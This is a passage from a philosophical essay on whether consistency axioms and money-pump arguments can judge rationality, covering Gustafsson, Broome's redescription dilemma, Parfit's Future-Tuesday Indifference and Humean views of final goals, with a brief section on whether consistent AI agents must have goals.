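- It can compare any two averages, so its preferences are complete.
- If one average is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third, so its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers 10 stamps to 6. If we give each prospect a half chance of turning into 100 stamps instead, the averages become 55 and 53, so it still prefers the first. Mixing in the same chance of a third prospect never reverses the order, so its preferences satisfy independence.
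- It prefers a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 stamps to 10 stamps for certain, because the average is 20. But it prefers the 10 stamps to a 0.5 per cent chance of 1,000, because that average is only 5. We can find such chances for any three quantities, so its preferences satisfy continuity.

A machine that wanted to destroy as many stamps as possible would pass just as easily, because none of the axioms depends on what the outcomes are.

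### Three swaps and 3 pounds

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money-pump argument, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. In Gustafsson's version, an academic has three job offers. A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first job has more prestige and pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is then large enough to matter more than the prestige.

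She holds contract A, and a corrupt dean charges her 1 pound for each swap she wants to make.

| Swap | Why she agrees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | 1 pound |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | 2 pounds |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | 3 pounds |

She now has contract A again and is 3 pounds poorer. The dean can start over and continue until she runs out of money.

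The argument does not depend on what A, B and C are. It does assume that she would rather have more money than less. To exploit the stamp-collecting machine, the dean would have to charge in stamps instead. The argument also assumes that she prefers each contract by enough to pay a pound for it. Gustafsson argues that anyone who really prefers one thing to another would give up something for it, however little.

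One objection is that few of us ever meet such a dean. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms. The review found no evidence that anyone was exploiting them in this way. Gustafsson replies that he never claimed money pumps were common. He thinks a person's rationality cannot depend on whether she is lucky enough to avoid a certain situation.

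Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that we don't need the trades. If the academic can simply pick one of the three contracts, she will prefer another to whichever she picks. On this view, the money pump only illustrates a fault that her preferences already have.

### Seeing the pump coming

Suppose the academic knows about all three offers in advance. She can then work backwards from the last one. If she holds B at that point, she will pay to swap it for A. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with A and be 3 pounds poorer. If she refuses it, she will keep C and be only 1 pound poorer. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying 1 pound for C. She pays the pound and stops there. She has bought something she prefers, and the dean has not exploited her.

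Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he has designed another one that defeats foresight. The academic again starts with A, and the dean tells her in advance what he will offer:

1. She can pay 1 pound to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B free of charge, and there will be no more offers.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C free of charge.

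She works backwards as before. At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and A minus a pound, and she pays the pound. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

Some critics distrust this kind of reasoning because it can require an agent to keep trusting her future self after she has behaved irrationally. Gustafsson's version does not require this. If the academic could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake, she could trust herself to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B is a mistake. By the same reasoning, refusing the first offer is a mistake too, because it would leave her with B. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can make her pay over a million dollars for a contract she already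 has.

### Sticking to a plan

The academic could also decide at the start to refuse everything and then stick to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* traces the dispute to Gustafsson's assumption that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier choices or options that are no longer available.

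Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all. Four of them are especially relevant here:

- She acts against her preference. When the dean offers her C, she keeps A because that was the plan. Gustafsson says this is irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about.
- Her plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants C. But then she escapes by giving up her circular preferences, which suggests that there was something wrong with them.
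- Her plan makes her unable to accept. But then she had an extra option at the start, which was to tie her own hands, and the original problem did not include it.
- She cares about sticking to her plan, or about not becoming a money pump, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too. The mere fact that she once made a plan gives her no reason to follow it, and once she can no longer keep A for free, that lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

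In the last reply, Gustafsson claims that it is irrational to want some things for their own sake, which he admits goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. His argument was supposed to work whatever the agent wants, but it now depends on ruling out certain wants.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, gives a reason to doubt Gustafsson's first reply. Her rule, which applies to the whole series of choices, is never to end up with an option that another available option "covers". Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything she prefers Y to. For the academic, A covers A minus a pound, because she prefers A to A minus a pound and prefers both to B. But nothing covers A, B or C. So she may end up with any of the three contracts, but she must not pay to keep the one she has. Following this rule will sometimes require her to act against a preference, but Levy's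 example shows that she must do that anyway when she picks one contract out of three.

Gustafsson could answer that this only shows how bad her preferences are. The two philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to each choice separately or to the whole series, and the money pump does not settle that. But they agree that the academic makes a mistake if she ends up paying for A when she could have kept it for nothing. An observer who sees this can call it a mistake without knowing which philosopher is right about circular preferences.

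Thoma argues in her thesis that only people who want to choose stably across times and situations have an instrumental reason to obey the axioms. Someone without that desire could avoid exploitation by briefly changing her preferences at the crucial moment. If Thoma is right, even the demand for consistency depends partly on what the agent wants.

An observer faces a more basic problem, which is that the academic may enjoy haggling with the dean. If so, her 3 pounds bought her three enjoyable rounds of haggling at a pound each.

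### Maurice and Herb

John Broome, who devised the case of the man in the burning hotel, also invented an imaginary man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly.

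Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, but they don't seem irrational. A natural way to defend him is to say that we described his options too crudely. For Maurice, staying at home is two different outcomes, depending on whether it makes him a coward. He ranks one first and the other last, so the circle disappears. Redescription, which the literature calls reindividuation, splits one outcome into several finer ones so that preferences that seemed inconsistent become consistent.

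People often have good reasons of this kind. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when she offers you a big apple and a small one, you take the small one. Your choices form a circle only if we ignore that taking the better of two apples is rude.

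Filipović's example of Herb shows the danger. Herb wants only to earn a high return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, but has no sensible reason for this. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can defend him against the charge of inconsistency in the same way. In the table, ">" means "preferred to".

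| Agent | First description | After redescription |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Home > Rome > mountaineering > home | Home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice |
| Herb | Fiat > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat | Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen |
| Anyone | A > B > C > A | A instead of B > B > C > A instead of C |

The redescription in the last row works for any circular preference among three options. If we may always redescribe outcomes this way, nobody's preferences can violate transitivity.

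Redescription also changes what kind of agent we think Herb is. Under the first description, he pursues an ordinary goal badly, but under the second, his preferences are consistent but odd, because he cares for its own sake which shares he turned down.

### Broome's dilemma

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this problem against the Humean view. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who believe that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational, from moderate Humeans, who believe that some combinations are irrational even though no single preference is. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C cannot rationally prefer C to A. Most people who are attracted to the Humean view are presumably moderates, since they want to be able to criticise Herb.

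Broome's argument against them, with its steps laid out, goes like this:

1. If we may split outcomes however we like, transitivity does not rule out any pattern of choices.
2. To rule some patterns out, we must either forbid certain splits or require people to be indifferent between certain outcomes.
3. In Herb's case, this means saying that it is irrational to prefer Fiat instead of Renault to Fiat instead of Volkswagen.
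4. But that is a single preference, and a Humean cannot call a single preference irrational.
5. So the moderate Humean must either let people choose in any pattern whatever, which makes her an extreme Humean, or accept that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which means that she is no longer a Humean.

A moderate might reply that she can criticise Herb without mentioning transitivity. Herb says he wants only a high return, and the return on a Fiat share does not depend on which other share he could have bought. Moderate Humeans also believe that preferences about means should fit preferences about ends, and Herb's preferences among shares do not fit his stated aim.

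This is a good criticism of Herb as Filipović describes him, but it works only because we know what Herb wants. If he said he also cared, for its own sake, about which shares he turned down, the moderate would have to withdraw the criticism. So she can still criticise people for choosing bad means to their ends, but she has not saved a test that ignores what those ends are.

### Attempts to limit redescription

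Broome himself gives up the Humean view. He would treat two outcomes as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may therefore count staying at home as two outcomes if it really would be cowardly, but Herb may not do the same with a Fiat share, because nothing good or bad about the share depends on the alternative.

Filipović objects that we often can't tell which differences should count. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down a trip to see them. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of choosing Fiat over Volkswagen doesn't. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome needs a list of feelings that we can rationally act on, which we can't get from consistency alone.

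Gustafsson has a similar view to Broome. He thinks we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. He needs a rule like this because the academic could otherwise escape his money pump by redescribing the outcomes. She could say that she prefers A minus a pound to B, but not when she could have kept A for free. So moderate Humeans cannot use the money-pump argument to defend their position, because it needs a limit on redescription that they are not entitled to.

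Dreier tried to save the moderate position by looking at preferences that nobody could act on. If Maurice's redescribed ranking is transitive, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because whenever mountaineering is on offer, he thinks it cowardly to stay at home. But he can imagine it and tell us what he would prefer. If he wouldn't prefer to stay at home in the imagined choice, or if he had never cared about cowardice and hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational after all.

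Mamou tests this proposal on Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She has no particular reason to prefer a home free of cowardice to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, even though her preferences seem just as reasonable as his. Dreier could reply that in her case we should split Rome instead of home. Mamou thinks that people would then have to check far too many imaginary choices before they could call themselves rational.

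Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier. He can say he would prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and supply every other imaginary preference the test requires. His answers would be consistent, so he would pass. Dreier also accepted that no behaviour could reveal such preferences, so an observer would have to ask Herb about them and trust what he says.

Mamou thinks Broome is wrong to expect decision theory to determine how an agent's options should be described. A decision theorist starts with a description and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice cannot claim that both the crude description and the finer one are complete. He is inconsistent if the crude description is complete, but not if the finer one is. We need a separate theory to choose between them.

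He illustrates this with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the first programme is described as one in which "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble. The number of deaths is the same in both versions. People are therefore inconsistent only if they care solely about the number of deaths, and not also about whether they are rescuing some people or leaving others to die.

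Filipović replies that a complete description of what Herb cares about would include which shares he turned down, so Herb would be consistent. The separate theory could exclude this detail, but then that theory would do everything Broome wanted done. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean view might still succeed at this earlier stage, so he has moved Broome's problem outside decision theory without solving it.

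Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing the options. Maurice's options are home, Rome and mountaineering, since he could choose each of them whatever the alternatives were. His preferences are not transitive, but Filipović accepts that they can still be rational. On this view, transitivity is a good rule for some kinds of decision but not all. Maurice could avoid switching repeatedly between options by accepting the first one he finds good enough.

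One advantage is that these are the options an exploiter can trade. Redescription does not protect Maurice from a money pump. He will pay to swap mountaineering for Rome, and then Rome for home. If the exploiter now offers him mountaineering, staying at home becomes cowardly, and he will pay again. Broome thinks this is unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, so if consistent preferences are supposed to protect people from exploitation, they should protect him here.

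But Filipović's solution also has a gap. He needs to say which decisions transitivity applies to, and he admits that much of this work remains. The natural explanation of why it applies to Herb but not to Maurice depends on what each of them wants. Herb wants only a high return, so he has no use for comparisons of this kind, whereas Maurice cares whether he is a coward.

### Whether consistent agents must have goals

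Writers on AI safety disagree about a related argument. If highly capable agents avoid needless losses, the argument goes, their preferences will satisfy the axioms. They will then act as if they were maximising expected utility, so we should expect them to pursue goals.

Critics reply that the last step does not follow. Even a machine that does nothing but twitch can count as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. We can treat each possible history of the world as a single outcome, and give a utility of 1 to every history in which the machine twitches at every moment and 0 to all the others. We could do the same for anything else it might have done, so the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour tells us almost nothing about it.

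This is redescription again, in its most extreme form. Dreier made a similar point about people. If someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, she can still be consistent, because Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are different outcomes.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it is not meant for agents with preferences over whole histories. If we assume that an agent cares only about simple things such as stamps or money, the axioms rule out a lot of behaviour, and a consistent agent will look as though it is pursuing something. That assumption is reasonable for many agents, but it concerns what they want and does not follow from the axioms. An agent could also avoid every money pump by refusing all trades, which would not show that it has a goal.

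So we cannot infer from consistency alone that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense, let alone what they are. A later formal result about inferring goals from behaviour makes this difficulty more precise.

### Consistent mistakes and reasonable inconsistency

Even if everyone agreed on how to describe an agent's options, the consistency test would miss many mistakes. The collector insists that the more expensive shop is cheaper, despite the evidence in both windows. If he never changes his mind, he will go there every time and never contradict himself. The devoted brother who believes that penicillin makes pneumonia worse is consistent too. Laboratory tests of consistency cannot detect a false belief that a person holds steadily enough.

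People can also have consistent preferences that misrepresent what they care about. Thoma points out that when a choice is difficult, we usually work out a preference from what we like and dislike about each option, and we can make mistakes in doing so. Someone might even come to prefer an option that is worse by her own standards in one respect and better in none. If her preferences were still consistent overall, she would pass the test despite having made a mistake about her own goals.

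Some people who seem reasonable also fail the test. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers two chocolate bars to one but will not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second bar. Her preferences violate continuity. Gustafsson can offer only what he calls almost a money-pump argument against her, because an exploiter who takes her money must accept a tiny chance of having to give her something in return.

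Another example is the self-torturer, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. He wears a device that gives him more money and slightly more pain each time he turns it up. At every setting he would rather go one step higher, but he would also rather be back at the start than at the last setting, where he is rich and in agony. Like most people, he wants money and dislikes pain, but his preferences are circular, and if he follows them one step at a time he will end up in agony.

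The most famous cases involve risk. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $1 million to a half chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. Many people find both preferences sensible, but no utility function fits them both. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means $1 million is worth more than half as much as $3 million, while the second means it is worth less than half as much.

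She violates independence, and Gustafsson has a money pump for her too. Suppose she holds a ticket with a two-thirds chance of getting her into a second draw, where she will have a half chance of $3 million, so her overall chance of $3 million is one-third. The exploiter tells her that if she reaches the second draw, he will offer to swap it for a certain $1 million. She knows she would accept, which would turn her ticket into a two-thirds chance of $1 million, and she likes that less than her original ticket. So she pays him now not to make the offer, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing the swap later.

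She can defend herself as Maurice did, by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is much worse than getting nothing in a lottery she would probably have lost anyway. If we count these as two different outcomes, her original preferences no longer violate independence. The axioms do not determine whether it is rational for her to care about that difference.

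## Whether a final goal can itself be irrational

Whether the woman with the lottery ticket is irrational depends on whether it makes sense for her to care about having turned down a guaranteed million. Answering that means judging something she wants for its own sake, and on the Humean view reason has no standard for judging such wants. But people who object to a final goal may mean several different things, and a Humean can agree with some of these objections.

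### Bad goals, goals without reasons and irrational goals

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Williams was willing to call him selfish and brutal, but thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him. If nothing this man cares about would lead him to treat his wife better, then on Williams's view he has no reason to. So we can call a goal bad without saying that the person has any reason to give it up.

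Someone can also have no reason for what she wants without being irrational, like the woman who mistook petrol for gin. In *Rationality and Reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) describes the opposite case, in which a patient does not know that a dangerous treatment would save her life. She has most reason to take it, but it would be irrational for her to do so. Parfit thinks that judgments about a person's reasons and her rationality differ only when she is ignorant of the relevant facts or has false beliefs about them.

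T. M. Scanlon used "irrational" more narrowly, so that a person can be mistaken about what is worth wanting without being irrational. Suppose a man judges that nothing speaks in favour of taking revenge, but still wants it. Scanlon would call him irrational, because his desire conflicts with his own judgment. If the man instead wants revenge because he thinks it is worth having, he may be badly wrong, but he is not irrational in Scanlon's sense.

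Structural rationality is how well a person's beliefs, goals and intentions fit together. Substantive rationality is how well their beliefs and goals respond to good reasons. Circular preferences and instrumental incoherence are structural faults, and Scanlon reserved the word "irrational" for faults of this kind. The criticism that there is no reason to have a goal is substantive, while the criticism that a goal is bad is moral and counts against the person's rationality only if they have reason to care about morality.

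A structural fault needs at least two attitudes that clash, so a single goal cannot have one by itself. Whether we find a fault also depends on how many of a person's attitudes we look at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants health above all but, out of habit, intends to have a smoke. If he smokes, his action fits his intention but not his strongest desire.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used "irrational" much more broadly than Scanlon, to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. Some of Hume's followers refuse to call any desire irrational. Parfit thought this disagreement would be trivial if they accepted that some desires give no good reason to act. Many of them do not accept this, so the disagreement is not only about how to use the word "irrational".

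### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

The best-known example of a supposedly irrational final goal is Future-Tuesday Indifference, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares greatly about how his future experiences will feel, and he cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

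The man has no false beliefs that could explain his choice. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will suffer the pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. The only explanation he can give for preferring the agony is that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks that is no reason, and concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

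People sometimes have a reason to choose the worse pain. They may see it as a penance, or hope that it will make them tougher or wiser. Parfit also doesn't think it is irrational to like or dislike a sensation. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many cannot bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He criticises only people's preferences among experiences that they already find pleasant or painful.

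No real person is indifferent to future Tuesdays, so Parfit compares the man with somewhat more familiar people. Many of us care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines another man who cares fully about the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half.

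Another man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, but cares little about those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. He says that someone who cared only about himself would be deplorable, but perhaps not irrational. The generous man is plainly the better of the two, so Parfit is not expressing moral disapproval when he calls the man's pattern of concern irrational.

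### What makes the line arbitrary

A Humean might accept the charge of arbitrariness and treat it as a criticism of how the man's desires fit together. The philosopher Michael Smith held that rational people avoid arbitrary distinctions among the things they want. If the man wants to avoid pain on Mondays and Wednesdays, and pain feels the same on Tuesdays, he should want to avoid it on Tuesdays too. This criticism does not imply that any of his desires is irrational by itself.

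A man who doesn't care about future agony on Tuesdays, but does on other days, could remove the mismatch by ceasing to care about future agony on any day. Richard Yetter Chappell says in *Parfit's Ethics* that this would only make his mistake worse. If we agree, our objection to the man is not only that he treats Tuesdays differently.

Parfit thought Humeans were not entitled to call any distinction arbitrary. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) quotes him as saying that a preference between two things is arbitrary when no facts about them give us a reason to have it. On this account, we can call the Tuesday man arbitrary only if we already know which facts give people reasons, and a Humean denies that we can know this without looking at what the man wants.

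Chappell, who wrote that post, thinks Parfit drew his conclusion too quickly. We can call the man arbitrary without mentioning reasons, because he treats Tuesdays differently from other days when only convention distinguishes them. But Chappell also imagines someone whose concern for her future pain depends on the phase of the moon. She cares fully about pain she will feel under a full moon, half as much about pain under a half moon, and not at all about agony under a new moon. The phases of the moon are natural facts, so she isn't arbitrary in the same way, but she still seems crazy.

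Her concern also falls smoothly as the moon wanes, so we can't accuse her of drawing an arbitrary line, as Parfit accused the man who discounts everything after 12 months. The only remaining objection is that the moon is no reason to care less about agony.

Readers of the post tried to defend the Humean. One pointed out that no two pains are exactly alike, because they always differ in time or place, so we need to know which similarities are relevant. He suggested that the agent might discover this herself. If she lived underground and learned only afterwards that last night's pain had come under a half moon, she might admit that the moon had nothing to do with it. Chappell answered that she need not admit this. Even in agony, she could say that she doesn't yet know how much the pain matters to her, because nobody has told her the phase of the moon.

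The same reader proposed that a distinction is arbitrary unless it follows from a general rule with no special exceptions. But "pain matters in proportion to the fullness of the moon" is such a rule, and it is odd only because of what it is about. Broome had a similar problem with Herb's shares, because he could not limit redescription without first deciding which differences it is rational to care about.

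### Three versions of the Tuesday man

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended Future-Tuesday Indifference, arguing that once we imagine a man with this attitude in detail, he either becomes two agents in conflict or stops looking irrational. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her two readings and adds a third.

On the first reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't mind the coming agony, but on Tuesday he minds it terribly and tries to undo what he arranged. This fits Parfit's description best, since Parfit says that the man cares about his pain in the normal way while a Tuesday lasts. It is almost as if a different person takes over his body once a week and the others plot against him. A dishonest surgeon could even make money from him:

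1. On Monday, the man pays a pound to move his mild Wednesday operation to Tuesday, where it will be agonising.
2. On Tuesday morning, he pays another pound to move it back.
3. On Wednesday, he has the operation he started with and is 2 pounds poorer.

This is a structural fault, and a Humean can criticise it without judging whether pain is worth avoiding. But the fault is in how the agent's preferences change, so it does not show that either set of preferences is irrational by itself.

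On the second reading, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. Because the pain doesn't make him suffer in the ordinary way, Indy doesn't fight with himself and no longer seems so irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy may have an ordinary preference to have his pains when they will bother him least. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. His indifference follows a change in how pain affects him, and this change happens to come on Tuesdays.

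Chappell's third reading removes the change. The man's psychology is the same all week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain feels as dreadful to him as it would on any other day. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

1. The machine will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after he has been brainwashed into thinking that it is Wednesday.
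2. The machine will make him suffer moderately on Wednesday.

A man who is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays must choose the first option. Indy has to choose too, and if he chooses the second, he was never indifferent to that suffering and had just been spared it. If he chooses the first, Chappell says, we can see that he only appeared reasonable.

The argument shows that Street's calm Indy is a different case from the one Parfit needs. It works less well against someone who accepts that the man would choose the first session but denies that he is irrational. On this reading, the man has no false beliefs or regrets, and his preferences are consistent. Chappell can point to no further fault, and relies on our sense that it is mad to choose much worse suffering because of the name of the day.

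Street can accept that the choice is bizarre. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. If the Tuesday man's judgments all support one another, his own outlook gives him no reason to mind.

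### Blades of grass, radios and a saucer of mud

The Tuesday man at least cares about pain, which everyone understands. Philosophers have also invented people whose goals are hard to understand, and not all of these people are irrational.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls said we would first look for another explanation, for example that he counts grass to avoid people because he is afraid of them. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepted that a life of counting grass is good for him.

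This man's goal is odd, but not unintelligible or irrational. He enjoys counting, and even Parfit would agree that enjoyment gives him a reason. Chappell mentions a harder case, someone who wants to count blades of grass "robotically". If this person gets nothing from it, not even enjoyment, the counting looks pointless.

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw that was off. He wouldn't do it to hear music or the news, or to break the silence. Quinn argued that such a state could explain his behaviour but could not give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He concluded that if a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, then desires cannot be what makes actions worth doing.

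A Humean may reply that Quinn has left out most of what wanting something is like. People who want something usually think about it with pleasure and are disappointed when they don't get it. If the radio man has these feelings too, he begins to look like someone with a peculiar hobby. Quinn could answer that we have made sense of him only by giving him something to enjoy.

As Quinn describes him, the radio man has a pointless goal, if he has a goal at all. He could also be irrational in Scanlon's narrow sense, but only if he judges that he has no reason to turn on radios and still wants to. If he has never considered whether he has a reason, he is not irrational in this sense.

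Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says, "I want a saucer of mud." When we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Anscombe thought we would then try to find out what seemed desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he delights in it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejected every such suggestion, we would not understand what he meant by saying he wanted it.

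So the saucer of mud example shows, at most, that the man lacks an intelligible goal, and it does not take much to supply one. Anscombe allowed that if he fetched things, kept them by him and guarded them, we could see that he wanted to own them, even though he might be an idiot.

Parfit was even more permissive. He borrowed from Thomas Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and called this an excellent whim, though he thought wanting parsley in the sea was a poor one. He also discussed a claim that certain couples had leapt to their deaths at the height of their ecstasy. They may have wanted their lives to end at the best moment, before the ecstasy could fade. Parfit thought this aim was unusual but not clearly irrational, whereas dying in order to end one's ecstasy seems crazy.

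Parfit concluded that people may rarely want things that are in no respect worth wanting. So even someone who thinks a final goal can be irrational should be slow to call a stranger's goal irrational, because a better description of it may show what he finds worth wanting in it.

### The case for the Humean view

Hume argued that a desire cannot be irrational because it cannot be false. Parfit replied that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives no reason to act. To resist this, a Humean needs to argue that means-ends reasoning has an authority that no other standard for action has.

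James Dreier argues that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He starts with a man who never applies means-ends reasoning to his goals. Giving this man the extra goal of reasoning well about means wouldn't help, because he wouldn't apply means-ends reasoning to that goal either. By contrast, we can easily give the Tuesday man a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, for example by offering him 100 pounds to rebook his operation, because he wants money and will take the means to it. No offer would work on someone who never moves from ends to means. Dreier infers that a person must accept means-ends reasoning to be able to receive reasons at all.

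The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows. Even if people need a certain ability in order to respond to reasons, this does not establish what their reasons are. Similarly, someone who refuses to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" cannot learn much from arguments, but nobody concludes that all reasons for belief come from this one form of inference, since good evidence for Q may be reason enough to believe it.

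If the only principle of means-ends reasoning is that reasons for an end are also reasons for the means, then a person with no reason for any end has no reason for anything. Chappell compares this to an irrigation system with no water in it. Most Humeans therefore add a desire-based theory, on which wanting something for its own sake gives a person a reason to pursue it.

Parfit pointed out that we could accept much of the second claim while rejecting the first. On what he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those of their present desires that are not irrational. We could then respect nearly all unusual goals and still criticise the Tuesday man.

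Kantians reject the Humean view for a different reason. The philosopher Walden contrasts Street with Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard holds that anyone who uses practical reason is thereby committed to Kant's basic moral principle, and so to particular duties. If she is right, some goals conflict with a commitment that every agent already has. Street denies that practical reasoning as such commits anyone to much.

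### Whether future agony matters to everyone

The main objection to the desire-based theory is Parfit's Agony Argument. Chappell presents it in roughly these steps:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and a reason to try to avoid it.
2. On a desire-based theory, people's reasons depend on what they want, and they have no reason to want anything for its own sake.
3. So nobody has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and someone who does not care about it has no reason to try.
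4. These conclusions conflict with the first step, so the theory is false.

"Agony" here means a state that feels entirely bad, so the example excludes masochists who get pleasure from pain.

David Sobel accepts the first step but thinks a desire-based theory can explain why people should try to avoid agony. His Reasons Transfer Principle says that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. Anyone in agony wants it to stop, so the Tuesday man will have a reason on Tuesday to be free of the pain. This gives him a reason on Monday to choose the milder operation.

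Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that Sobel has not justified the principle. Sobel says that a person who follows it serves her own concerns, but this assumes that her future concerns already count today, which is the point in dispute. The fact that she will be the same person later does not show that those concerns count now. My birthday in ten years will also be mine, but I have no reason to celebrate it today.

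The principle also seems too demanding. Suppose you learn that you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. You don't think caring only about that would be wrong, but it doesn't attract you now. According to Shemmer, Sobel's principle would still give you a reason to start working towards getting rich.

Chappell raises a different objection, that Sobel has answered only half of the argument. Sobel may have shown that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the agony, but not that he has a reason to want to avoid it. If desires give people reasons no matter what the desires are for, an equally strong desire to be in agony would count for just as much.

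Humeans can also reject the first step. Many of them think only present desires give people reasons, and Shemmer counts Williams and Street among them. Shemmer also thinks desires give people reasons, but he thinks people's future reasons sometimes matter now. His example is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. When someone warns him that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, he says he couldn't care less.

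Shemmer points out that we often misjudge what we care about, so it can be sensible to adopt a steady policy of taking the future into account, however we feel. The mountaineer may care about his future more than he realises, in which case a Humean can criticise him for being mistaken about his own goals. This criticism would not apply to the Tuesday man, because Parfit stipulates that his indifference is genuine.

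### Reasons that do not depend on wanting

On Parfit's theory, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. When someone helps a person in need, her reason is normally that the person needs help, not that she wants to help. Parfit says desire-based theories often seem right because what people want is usually worth having in some way. Fulfilling a desire may also bring pleasure or prevent distress and distraction, and these are reasons too. To tell the theories apart, we need cases like the moon-watcher's, in which someone wants something that isn't worth wanting.

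Parfit's theory explains our reaction to these cases directly. Agony is worth avoiding because of how it feels, and neither the calendar nor the moon changes that. But the theory relies on truths about what matters that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and many philosophers find it hard to see what such truths could be or how we would know them. Parfit compared our knowledge of them to our knowledge of arithmetic, which we get by thinking rather than observation.

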